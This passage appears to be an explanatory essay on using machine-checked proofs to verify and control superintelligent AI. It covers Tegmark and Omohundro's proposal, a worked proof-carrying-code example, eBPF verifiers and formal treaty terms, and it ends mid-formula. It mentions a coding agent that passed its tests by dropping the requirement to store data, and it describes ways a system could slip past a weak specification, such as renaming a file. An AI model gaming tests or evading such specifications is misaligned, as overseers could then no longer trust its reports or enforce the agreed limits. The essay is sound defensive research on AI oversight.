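# Machine-checkable proofs as a substitute for reading a superintelligence's code

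## Why a checked proof might replace reading the code

A formal proof is a chain of steps, each following a fixed logical rule, that a machine can check without understanding what the proof is about. Mathematicians use formal proofs to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that a program never does some particular harmful thing. People could not read and understand the code of a mind far more capable than they are, so some AI safety researchers have proposed that such a system deliver its program together with a formal proof that the program meets an agreed condition. A small program, simple enough for people to understand, would then check whether the proof is valid.

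Suppose a government lets a superintelligence run in a large data centre on condition that it never copies itself to machines outside. The condition is of little use if nobody can tell whether the system is meeting it. States have the same problem with one another. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of an agreement on AI can depend on whether each state can determine that the others comply. But a human inspector in a foreign data centre can hope to understand what is there. A system far beyond human ability could disclose all its code, in good faith or bad, and its readers could still be unable to tell whether it would meet the condition.

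Some proofs are already too long for people to read. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that the AI company Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines of AI-written text. Instead of reading them, he ran the checking software in an isolated part of his computer, but it ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for any of the proof until the software had checked all of it, which it did once the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic's model Claude has since written 180 million lines of proofs about open-source software, as Smith (2026) describes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

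### What a proof checker does

A toy system shows the kind of work involved. In it, 0 means zero and an S in front of a number means "the next number", so SS0 is two. The system has one starting line, `even 0`, and one rule, which lets anyone write `even SSx` from a line `even x`. Here is a formal proof that six is even.

1. `even 0` (the starting line)
2. `even SS0` (the rule, from line 1)
3. `even SSSS0` (the rule, from line 2)
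4. `even SSSSSS0` (the rule, from line 3)

Checking line 3 means comparing it with line 2 to see whether it has exactly two more S's. The result would be the same if "even" were replaced throughout with a nonsense word. If someone adds `even SSS0`, the derivation fails, however clever its author, because no earlier line has exactly two fewer S's.

The *prover* is the person or program that produces the proof. The *proof checker* is the program that accepts or rejects it by testing each step against the rules. For serious work, people use a *proof assistant*, which is software for writing formal proofs with a built-in checker. Lean, the system Buzzard was using, is a proof assistant. Its rules are far richer than the toy's, but its checker also tests only whether each step follows the rules.

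The checker cannot verify that the theorem states what people intended. Xena gives the example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but would reject any attempted proof. People would discover this mistake because they couldn't prove the theorem. If a mistake instead made the theorem weaker but left it true, the checker would accept a valid proof without revealing the mistake.

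When a theorem is about a program, its statement is the *specification*, which states what the program must or must not do. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, gives the example of lean-zip, a data-compression program written in Lean. Its central requirement is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original, at any compression setting. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, while tests try only selected inputs. Lorica also recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed the tests.

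A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. Suppose a program sets a counter to 0 and adds 2 forever, and its specification requires that the counter never be odd. Watching the counter can't prove that the program meets this specification, because the program never stops. But the counter starts even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and an even number is not odd. Those three facts cover every step of every run. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe this as the usual form of a safety proof. The prover finds an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation.

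The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the specification, the checker and the computer that runs the checker, but not the prover.

### Finding is hard, checking is easy

Anyone can multiply two numbers with pencil and paper, but recovering them from their product can take enormous labour. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of products of two large primes as a challenge. A team factored the 250-digit entry in 2020, using tens of thousands of computers over several months, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Claude to factor RSA-896, which has 270 digits. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, this took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of work on a single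 graphics processor.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two factors in full, so a reader can begin checking by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. With a decimal point after the first digit, the factors begin 6.366 and 6.472, which multiply to about 41.20, and RSA-896 begins 4120. These checks don't establish the digits in between, but a computer can multiply the full factors in far less than a second, so a reader can confirm the result without trusting Weis or knowing how he found the factors.

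Factoring may not stay hard. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports two factoring records in just over two weeks. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These results are bad for ciphers, which depend on certain problems staying hard. Proof checking instead needs proofs to be easy to check and false statements to have no proofs, and an AI that finds proofs faster threatens neither.

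P versus NP is, roughly, the question of whether finding a solution is harder in general than checking one. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that settle an algebraic analogue, long regarded as a warm-up, but leave the main question open.

Kang and Kim classify statements by what it takes to confirm them. "This program is safe" means that no violation occurs for any input after any number of steps. Logicians call a statement of this form Π₁, and no finite list of passed tests can confirm it. "This statement has a proof" is a Σ₁ statement, which claims that something exists, so a single example confirms it. A safety proof is therefore a finite object that establishes a claim about every possible run. Checking the proof always ends within a number of steps that one can bound in advance, but searching for one may never end,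 and there is no general rule for when to give up.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, based a plan for controlling superintelligent AI on this asymmetry. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) divides making a safe program into four jobs: discovering the algorithms and knowledge it needs, writing the specification, writing code that meets the specification, and proving that the code does so. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification, with AI assistance, and expect AI to do the rest. They write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." People would have to understand only the specification and the checker, and Tegmark and Omohundro say the checker can be a few hundred lines long.

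With a checked proof, the prover's intentions don't matter, at least for the property in the specification. If a hostile system submits a valid proof, its program has that property. The checker rejects invalid proofs, and a program without an accepted proof does not run.

*Proof-carrying code* is a program that comes with its own proof. George Necula and Peter Lee tried out the idea in the 1990s on small filters for network traffic. Tegmark and Omohundro extend it to hardware. *Provably compliant hardware* provably meets a formal specification; one of their examples is a graphics processor that runs only proof-carrying code. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks a proposed action against a formal specification before the action takes place. It could be built into a drone, a factory or a DNA synthesiser. The device would then be unable to perform a forbidden action, whereas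 an ordinary contract relies on the fear of being taken to court. A *provable meta-contract* governs how other contracts are made and changed, for instance by fixing the voting procedure for an update.

The proposal's example is a terrorist group that wants AI to help it design, manufacture and spread a virus. Design software would withhold any molecule without a safety proof, the DNA synthesiser would not start without one, and the drones meant to disperse the virus would not take off. The group would have to get past the checks on every device in the chain.

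A small version of this already exists in software engineering. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents write all the code and proofs for a set of checkers, and the design assumes that any agent may be wrong or game its objective. A specification enters the trusted base only after a human reviews it. The checkers may reject a correct answer, which makes the system less useful but never lets a false claim through. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also errs toward rejection, and would sometimes reject a harmless program because nobody had found its proof.

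A checked proof gives people grounds for relying on a program they still do not understand. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has checked, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not convinced himself by studying them. That is a real loss for a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem holds, but someone who only wants a program to do what was promised can accept it, provided the checker is trustworthy.

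Tegmark and Omohundro argue in their 2023 paper that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from the same year, Tegmark uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible; an argument that would persuade a judge is not enough. The claim about falsehoods holds as long as the logic is consistent. The claim about physics also requires the physical machine to match the formal description that the proof covers. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, disputes the paper's claims and urges extreme scepticism that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In the discussion under the essay, Omohundro replies that engineers must design systems from the outset so that their safety can be formally verified.

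Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models of a theory can be proved in that theory. They reason that because real computers have finitely many states, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof, and a capable enough adversary may find out how. This is right in principle, since a complete list of the states a machine can reach would itself be a proof. But Kang and Kim point out that a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, and with billions of bits nobody can go through them all. Among idealised programs with unlimited memory, some safe ones have no proof of safety at all in a given theory. So when a search for a proof fails, the program may be dangerous, or it may be safe but have a proof too long for anyone to find.

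### Six conditions

The argument for relying on a checked proof in place of reading the code comes down to six conditions.

1. People can state the term of the agreement formally.
2. The formal statement says what the parties agreed.
3. Someone or something can find a proof that the program satisfies the statement.
4. The checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false.
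5. The program in the proof is the program that the machine runs.
6. The guarantee survives when the system changes.

Kang and Kim give a shorter list of four things that an accepted safety proof depends on but does not establish: a sound checker, a consistent logic, adequate definitions, and a formal model that matches the deployed system. The checker and the logic belong under condition 4, since a checker that correctly applies inconsistent rules will accept a proof of any claim. Definitions fall under condition 2, and the match with the deployed system falls under condition 5. Conditions 1, 3 and 6 do not come up because Kang and Kim start from one fixed program whose proof has already passed.

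Mathematicians can take most of these conditions for granted because nobody is attacking their theorems. Under the data-centre agreement, however, the other party may be looking for a gap. For example, a specification that forbids the system from sending out a particular file is formal enough to meet condition 1, but it fails condition 2 if the system can send the same contents under another name. Any one of the six conditions can fail while the other five hold, so each must be tested separately, in this order.

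## Proof-carrying code, worked through on a small program

The procedure that Tegmark and Omohundro want to use on superintelligent systems began with programs of fewer than 50 instructions. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, addressed a problem in operating systems. Some applications run much faster if they can place some of their own code inside the core of the operating system, but code there can reach all of the computer's memory, so careless or malicious code could overwrite anything. Operating systems dealt with this by interpreting the code one instruction at a time, adding a test before each memory access, or accepting only the output of a trusted compiler. Necula and Lee instead asked the code's author to send a proof that the code was safe.

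### The receiver's policy

Here the operating system is the receiver and the code's author is the producer. The receiver first publishes a *safety policy* with three parts. The *precondition* is what the receiver guarantees when it starts the code. The *verification-condition generator* is a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, called its *verification condition*, that must be true for the program to run without breaking the policy. The *axioms* are the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use.

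Necula and Lee's example uses a table inside the operating system with one entry for each user's process. Each entry consists of two neighbouring words, a tag and a data word. Users can install code that works on their own entry, and when the operating system starts that code, it puts the address of the tag in register r0. A word is 8 bytes, so the data word is at address r0 + 8. The code may read both words, but it may never change the tag, and it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. It may not read or change any other entry in the table.

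In slightly plainer notation than Necula and Lee's, with `mem[a]` for the contents of address a, the precondition is:

```
readable(r0)
and readable(r0 + 8)
and (if mem[r0] ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8))
```

The original has one more clause, that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number, because the processor's arithmetic wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. The prohibitions need no clauses of their own. Nothing in the precondition makes the address in r0 writable, so no proof can justify a write to the tag. The precondition also doesn't mention any other entry, so no proof can justify reading or writing one.

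Necula and Lee define "safe" using an imaginary processor that behaves like the real one, a DEC Alpha, except that it tests whether an address is readable before each read and writable before each write. If a test fails, the processor stops. A program is safe if it never fails a test. The real Alpha makes no such tests, but a safety proof shows that they would all succeed, so the program will behave identically on the real chip and run at full speed.

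### Working backwards through the program

This program adds one to the data word if the tag permits it:

```
1  r1 := mem[r0]          load the tag
2  if r1 = 0, go to 6     skip to the end if it is zero
3  r2 := mem[r0 + 8]      load the data word
4  r2 := r2 + 1           add one
5  mem[r0 + 8] := r2      store the result
6  return
```

The generator starts at the last line and works up. For each line it computes what must be true just before that line for the rest of the program to run safely. There is a rule for each kind of instruction:

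- Before a return, nothing needs to be true, since this policy makes no demands on the final state.
- Before a store, the address must be writable, and the next line's condition must hold for the memory as it will be after the store.
- Before a load, the address must be readable, and the next line's condition must hold with the loaded value in place of the register.
- Before an addition, the next line's condition must hold with the sum in place of the register.
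- Before a branch, the condition at the target must hold if the program will jump, and the condition at the next line must hold if it won't.

Applied to the six lines, from the bottom up, these rules give:

```
6  true
5  writable(r0 + 8)
4  writable(r0 + 8)
3  readable(r0 + 8) and writable(r0 + 8)
2  if r1 ≠ 0 then (readable(r0 + 8) and writable(r0 + 8))
1  readable(r0) and
   (if mem[r0] ≠ 0 then (readable(r0 + 8) and writable(r0 + 8)))
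```

Line 4 changes r2, but r2 does not occur in the condition below it, so the condition does not change. Line 2 jumps to line 6 if the tag is zero. The condition there is "true", so only the nonzero case needs a proof. Line 1 loads the tag into r1, so `mem[r0]` replaces r1 in the condition.

The producer has to prove the theorem that, for all register values and memory contents, the precondition implies the condition at line 1. Here the proof is easy. The condition requires only `readable(r0)` and, when `mem[r0]` is not zero, `readable(r0 + 8)` and `writable(r0 + 8)`. The precondition contains the first two, and its last clause gives `writable(r0 + 8)` when `mem[r0]` is not zero.

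Necula and Lee made their own version of this program deliberately awkward, to imitate what an optimising programmer might write. It loads the data word before reading the tag, overwrites r0 halfway through, and finds the tag by adding 8 to its address and then subtracting 8. Their theorem prover still found the proof without help. The only new rule it needed was that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. On a machine with wrap-around arithmetic, this is true only if r0 was a valid 64-bit number to begin with, which is why the precondition has the extra clause.

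Now delete line 2, so that the program increments the data word whatever the tag. The condition at line 1 becomes:

```
readable(r0) and readable(r0 + 8) and writable(r0 + 8)
```

The first two parts follow from the precondition as before. But the precondition guarantees `writable(r0 + 8)` only when the tag is nonzero, and without the branch the proof can't assume that it is. An entry with a zero tag and a protected data word satisfies the precondition but violates the condition. So the theorem is false, and if the axioms are sound, no producer can prove it, however capable. A branch with its test reversed would also fail, because the producer would then have to prove that the data word is writable when the tag *is* zero.

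### Checking the proof, and tampering with it

The receiver extracts the program from the delivery, runs its own copy of the generator to recompute the condition instead of taking it from the producer, and checks that the enclosed proof proves exactly that condition. If it does, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes with no further tests. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds on their version of the table program. They thought the checking method was simple enough that programmers who distrusted the public version could write their own.

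Suppose somebody intercepts the delivery and changes line 5 to write at r0 + 16, the address of the tag in the next user's entry. The receiver recomputes the condition, which now contains `writable(r0 + 16)`, and rejects the old proof because it proves a different theorem. Altering only the proof produces either a broken step or a proof of the wrong theorem. An attacker who alters both the program and the proof and still passes the check has proved that the altered program obeys the policy.

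Necula and Lee conclude that tampering is always "either detected or harmless", but harmless here means harmless under the policy. If the attacker changes line 4 to add 1,000 instead of 1, the condition stays the same, because r2 does not appear in it. The old proof still passes and the program runs. It does no damage to the operating system, but it may leave the wrong value in the user's data word. The policy therefore has to cover everything the receiver cares about.

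A digital signature shows who produced a program, but people can sign unsafe programs too. With proof-carrying code, the receiver doesn't have to trust the producer.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters. These are small routines that look at every packet of data arriving from the network and decide whether an application wants it. Because they run on every packet, speed matters. Under the policy, a filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. Jumps could only go forward, so every filter was certain to finish. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the processor's own assembly language:

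| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Finding a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking one. The prover's makers described it as a toy. When it got stuck, a programmer had to add a fact of arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero. The prover stored these facts, and after a while it handled most practical filters unaided. But a proof can use such a fact as an axiom only if the receiver accepts it too, and a single false axiom on the receiver's list could let an unsafe program through.

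The filters were faster than those made by the three rival methods. On a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University, the standard interpreter took about ten times as long. Filters with a test before each memory operation were also slower, by roughly a quarter, and so were filters written in a safe programming language, Modula-3. Part of the advantage over Modula-3 came from the fact that an Ethernet packet is at least 64 bytes long. Necula and Lee put this in the precondition, where a proof could use it. Programmers had no way to give this fact to the Modula-3 compiler, so it left in tests that could never fail.

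The one-time proof check delays the start. For the filter that picks out one port, proof-carrying code overtook the interpreter after 1,200 packets, overtook Modula-3 after 10,500, and overtook the code with added tests after 28,000. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so overtaking all three took about half a minute.

These conditions are favorable because the programs are tiny, the same people wrote them and the policy, and none of them contains a loop. A producer who cannot prove that a memory access is safe can put a test in front of it. This makes the program slightly slower but the proof easy, because the needed fact is known after the test, as it was after line 2 of the table program. Necula and Lee never had to do this for their filters.

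### Why loops need invariants

Working backwards fails when a program jumps backwards. This routine reads through a packet one word at a time:

```
1  i := 0
2  if i ≥ length, go to 6
3  r4 := mem[packet + i]
4  i := i + 8
5  go to 2
6  return
```

The condition at line 2 depends on the condition at line 3, which depends on line 4, then on line 5, and then on line 2 again. The generator would go round forever. To stop it, the producer attaches an invariant to line 2. The counter in the previous section had the invariant "the number is even"; here a suitable one is "the precondition still holds, and i is a multiple of 8". The generator can now treat the routine as separate stretches without loops, and it asks for a proof of each:

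- On arrival from line 1, the invariant holds. It does, since 0 is a multiple of 8.
- If the invariant holds and i is less than the length, the read at line 3 is safe. The filters' precondition makes every such address readable, provided that i is a multiple of 8.
- After line 4 the invariant holds again. It does, since adding 8 to a multiple of 8 gives another, and the loop changes nothing that the precondition mentions.

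*Proof-Carrying Code*, a later textbook chapter by Necula, points out that this is a proof by induction. It also explains that the receiver can use an invariant from the same untrusted source as the program because the receiver never assumes the invariant without also demanding a proof of it. If the producer claims that i is always less than the length, the claim fails on the final pass, when i reaches the length. If the producer claims only that i is a whole number, the claim is true but useless, because i might then be 3, and the precondition does not make `packet + 3` readable. Either invariant would leave the producer unable to prove the program safe, without putting the receiver at risk.

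Finding good invariants is the hard part, and Necula and Lee called it the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically for assembly language. They tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for network packets, and had to write its invariant by hand. The routine was twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and the check took 3.6 milliseconds. Necula's chapter describes a second source of invariants, a compiler that writes them down as it translates the program. The compiler can do this because it already knows what kind of value each register holds, and nobody has to trust it either.

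Invariants also keep proofs short. The formula for a branch includes the conditions for both of its paths, so a long run of branches can repeatedly double the size of the formula and its proof. An invariant placed between the branches splits the formula into manageable pieces. A program that can jump backwards may run forever, even if every memory access is proven safe. If the receiver wants the program to finish, the policy must also require a proof that it does.

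### The part that people must still trust

The trusted base in Necula and Lee's scheme includes the checker, the axioms and the generator. The generator's rules fit on a few lines for a handful of instructions, but they grow for real software. Wu, Appel and Stump counted about 26,000 trusted lines in Necula's later system for Java programs in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (2003). The generator took up 23,000 of them and the proof checker only 1,400.

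Appel (2001) writes in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that a bug in the generator "will lead to the wrong formula being proved and checked". The program can then be unsafe even though every step of the proof is valid and the checker works perfectly. An unsound axiom can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues mention that other researchers had found an unsound rule among those the Java system used to reason about data types.

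Andrew Appel's group at Princeton set out to find how small the trusted part could be. They removed the generator and defined the processor inside the logic. A machine state consists of the registers and memory, and each instruction has a definition that specifies the next state. If an instruction adds register 2 to register 3 and puts the sum in register 1, for example, then in the next state register 1 holds the sum and the other registers and memory are unchanged. The definition of a load also requires the address to be readable. If it isn't, there is no next state. These definitions describe Necula and Lee's imaginary processor, which stops in such cases, as formulas that a proof can refer to.

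A state is safe if every state the machine can reach from it has a next state. A program is safe if, wherever in memory it is loaded, the machine is in a safe state when it starts the program. The theorem for a particular program has the form `safe(8420; 2837; 2938; 2384)`, where the numbers are the machine instructions, so the theorem doesn't depend on an assembler or compiler being correct.

The producer must now supply any shortcuts that the generator and the rules about types used to provide. It may use any method of reasoning, old or new, but must prove from basic logic and arithmetic that the method is sound. Appel also sees this as a gain in flexibility, because a producer can bring an argument for safety that the receiver's designers never thought of. That freedom could matter a great deal when the producer is far more capable than the receiver.

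Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built the receiver's side for the Sparc, a processor made by Sun Microsystems, and counted every line that its users would have to trust:

| Part of the trusted base | Lines |
|---|---|
| What each processor instruction does | 1,005 |
| How numbers encode the instructions | 460 |
| Axioms and definitions of arithmetic | 160 |
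| Axioms and definitions of logic | 135 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| **Whole specification** | **1,865** |
| Proof checker, in C | 803 |
| **Total** | **2,668** |

Systems for running Java programs, which similarly restricted what foreign code could do, had trusted bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines. Appel and colleagues cite an estimate that early web browsers with Java contained about one security bug for every 3,000 lines. If that rate carried over, which is doubtful, a Java system of 200,000 lines would have more than 60 such bugs and the Princeton system would have about one.

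Keeping the trusted base small made the proofs much larger. Wu and colleagues report that in this prototype, the proof of a program's safety could be 1,000 times as large as the program, compared with about four times in one of Necula's versions. In their solution, the producer first sends a set of rules for reasoning about programs, with a full proof that each rule is sound, and the receiver checks these once. Each new program then needs only a small file that guides the receiver through the rules. The additional machinery brought the trusted base to 3,034 lines.

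### The statement outweighs the checker

In the Princeton system, the checker's 803 lines are less than a third of what people have to trust. The rest is the specification, most of which describes the Sparc processor rather than defining safety. The definition of safety takes 105 lines, and the description of the Sparc takes 1,465. Of those, 1,005 lines describe what the instructions do, which is more than half of the whole specification. The processor description is needed because stating that a program never reads the wrong address requires defining what reading is, and that takes a good part of the processor's manual, written in formal logic.

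Even part of the checker is there to make the specification readable. Only 278 of its lines store and test proofs. Another 428 are a parser, which translates ordinary notation into the checker's internal format. Proofs already arrive in that format, so they don't need the parser. Appel and colleagues added it so that people could read the specification's 1,865 lines in ordinary notation, because the internal version has 22,270 entries and they judged it impossible for a human to read and trust directly.

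A faulty checker is also easier to catch than a faulty specification. A receiver worried about the checker can run the same proof through another one written by somebody else, as Appel and colleagues did with a much larger program called Twelf. Someone worried about the C compiler can read the 3,900 machine instructions it produced from the checker, which is tedious but possible. But both checkers test proofs of the same theorem, so a second checker wouldn't reveal a mistake in the specification. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent version of the specification. They suggest comparing it with reality instead, for instance by turning the description of the processor into a simulator and running programs on both the simulator and a real Sparc.

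Some errors in the description of the processor do no harm. Appel and colleagues described only part of the Sparc's instruction set, and any instruction they left out counts as illegal, so the worst result is that the receiver rejects a good program. An instruction described wrongly can do harm, because the proof is then about a processor that does not exist. Every description also leaves something out. Necula and Lee omitted the Alpha's cache, timing and interrupt handling because they thought a complete description would be extremely complex and probably hard to trust. That was sensible for packet filters, but it means their proofs establish nothing about what a program might reveal through its timing.

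Memory safety is among the simplest useful policies, and it concerns only what happens inside one processor. A specification for the data-centre agreement would also have to describe connections to outside machines and define what counts as a copy.

### Proof-carrying code in Linux

The packet filter has since grown into a way of extending the whole operating system. Linux lets applications load small programs, now called eBPF programs, into its kernel. A part of Linux called the verifier determines whether each program is safe, and it has to find the argument for safety itself as well as check it. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*, report that the verifier had about 10,000 lines of code and was growing, with ten publicly listed vulnerabilities in 2021 alone. In one earlier bug, the verifier truncated two numbers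 after a shift operation instead of before it. It calculated that a register held 0 when it really held −2, and so accepted a program that wrote to memory just before the array it was allowed to use.

Nelson and colleagues built a prototype, ExoBPF, that returns to Necula and Lee's division of labour. Applications supply proofs in Lean, and the receiver only checks them. Writing a separate proof for every program would be tedious, so they wrote an analyser similar to the one in Linux and proved once that whatever it accepts is safe. That general proof is 28 megabytes and takes 7.5 seconds to check. The part specific to their example program is 8 kilobytes and takes another 1.3 seconds. This is slow compared with the milliseconds that checking took in 1996, but the receiver could save the result of the general check and reuse it.

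*bpf* (Sun, 2025), a set of changes proposed to the Linux developers, is a more modest plan that keeps the existing verifier and uses proofs only where needed. When the verifier can't confirm that a memory access is safe, it generates the exact condition that must be proved. A large external program, which nobody has to trust, searches for a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside Linux tests whether the proof is valid. With this help, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The largest proofs were over 8 megabytes and took about 3 seconds to check.

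*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype that adopts more of the original scheme, including loop invariants that the producer supplies. The checker tests that each invariant holds when the loop starts, still holds after each pass and shows that the memory accesses are safe, but it never searches for invariants itself. So far the prototype handles only some kinds of eBPF program. Fink names the safety policy as a central design problem. The policy has to cover every instruction, every service that Linux offers these programs and every resource they can hold, and it has to change whenever Linux does.

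## Choosing treaty terms that can be stated formally

Nobody can prove that a program complies with a treaty term unless the parties can define every word of the term in a model they all accept. Necula and Lee could define "readable" and "writable" by listing addresses, but no processor manual defines "copy".

To formally state the term "the system sends at most a million bytes a day", the parties must define "byte", "sends" and "day". Everyone agrees what a byte is. "Sends" could mean that the program passes data to the network card. That is easy to define, but both parties must accept that the network card is the only way out. "Day" is harder, because nothing in a program's instructions fixes how long they take to run, so the model must include a clock that both parties trust. If they cap the total number of bytes instead, they can leave the clock out.

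Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on computer security, lists four stages: working out what a community needs, writing that as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and verifying that the system meets the requirement. A proof checker helps only with the last stage. The parties themselves have to agree on the needs and the model, whoever drafts the formal text.

### Safety, liveness and comparisons between runs

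Terms also differ in how a program can breach them. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. They define a property as a set of runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

A *safety property* means, informally, that something bad never happens. Formally, every breach has a point of no return:

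```
P is a safety property if,
for every run t that breaks P, there is a number i such that
every run with the same first i states as t also breaks P
```

A cap of 1,000,000 on the total number of bytes a program sends is a safety property, because once the program sends one more, nothing it does later can undo the breach. An inspector with a complete log could identify when the breach happened.

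A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. No matter how a run starts, it can still go on to satisfy the property. "The system answers every inspection request" is an example. Even if the system has ignored a request for ten years, it might still answer tomorrow, so no finite log can show a breach.

Many terms combine a safety property with a liveness property. "After a request, the system sends nothing else until it has answered, and it does answer" requires that no other message goes out first (safety) and that the answer comes (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way. Given a property P, let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued to a run in P. S is a safety property. Let L contain all the runs in P and all the runs outside S. The runs in both S and L are exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness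 property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning can be continued to a run in P, that run is in L, and if it can't, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

To prove the safety part, the prover finds an invariant, as with the counter that was always even. To prove the liveness part, it finds a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of tasks left before shutdown.

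A promise is of little use in a treaty if nobody can ever catch the other side breaking it. Adding a deadline makes a breach detectable. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, points out that a promise of something good within a certain time has many characteristics of a safety property. For example, if the system must answer within a minute, the log will show a breach after a minute of silence.

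Some terms don't concern single runs at all. Suppose a program reads a secret bit and sends "hello" if the bit is 0 and "good morning" if it is 1. Either greeting is harmless by itself, but anyone who knows the program can read the secret from the choice. To see the leak, one has to compare two runs. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the classic definition of the property that this program lacks, *noninterference*. As SRI, the institute where researchers developed the theory, describes it, nothing that one part of a system does can influence what another part later sees. For a program that makes no random choices, a simple version is:

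```
for all runs t and u of the program:
    if t and u have the same public inputs,
    then t and u have the same public outputs
```

The greeting program violates this, because two runs with the same public inputs and different secret bits send different greetings. Noninterference also covers evasions that a ban on sending out a particular file could miss. If the file's contents count as a secret input, any message that depends on them is a breach, even if they have been renamed, encrypted or paraphrased.

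*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses its title as the name for requirements on a program's whole set of runs. It also gives the formula for a blunter term, which forbids writing to the network after reading from a file. This term is an ordinary safety property and easier to prove, but it would stop a program that had read its settings from a file from sending a weather report. Noninterference would allow the report but not a password prompt, since every rejected guess reveals something about the password.

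Clarkson and Schneider also describe how a program can violate a secrecy policy that its design meets. Suppose a design leaves open whether the program outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the design meets the policy that they must not depend on it. If a programmer completes the design by always outputting the secret bit, every run of the finished program is one the design allowed, but the program now publishes the secret. This cannot happen with a property that each run meets or fails on its own, because removing runs never adds a bad one. For terms about secrets, a proof about the design may therefore not be enough, and the parties should ask for one about the finished program.

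### Sorting the terms

The table sorts twelve candidate terms by how much of the world a model would have to describe.

| Term | What the model must describe | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| **The program alone** | | |
| Stay within a memory limit | Instructions and memory | Safety |
| Use only permitted channels | Instructions for input and output | Safety |
| Send at most a set number of bytes | The same, with a running total | Safety |
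| Change no code without approval | Where code is stored, and what a valid approval looks like | Safety |
| Let nothing sent depend on a secret file | Inputs and outputs, marked secret or public | Noninterference |
| **The program and its hardware** | | |
| Stay under a compute ceiling | Every processor the system can use | Safety |
| Halt within N steps of a stop signal | The program, and the wiring that carries the signal | Safety, thanks to the deadline |
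| Make no copies elsewhere | Every physical way out, and what counts as a copy | Safety, once "copy" has a definition |
| **People and the world** | | |
| Do no harm | Bodies, societies, and what causes what | Depends on the definition of harm |
| Do not deceive | What the system believes and what its listeners will conclude | Depends on the definition of belief |
| Do not manipulate | How people change their minds, and which influences are fair | Depends on the definition of fair influence |
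| Act in good faith | The system's intentions and the purpose of the agreement | No usable definition |

The first group has difficulties too. A program that follows instructions from a file can change its behaviour completely without changing any of its code. To work, the ban on code changes would have to count such files as code, along with the numbers inside a neural network, but then the system could not learn anything without permission.

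The second group is difficult because software cannot detect everything that the hardware does. A program can count its own calculations and stop at the ceiling while a second machine continues the work. A proof about the first program remains valid, even though the parties wanted to limit the total number of calculations.

### Two terms written as formulas

For the byte cap, let `t[i]` be the state at step i of run t, and let `sent(s)` be the number of bytes the program has passed to the network card by the time it reaches state s.

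```
for every run t and every step i:
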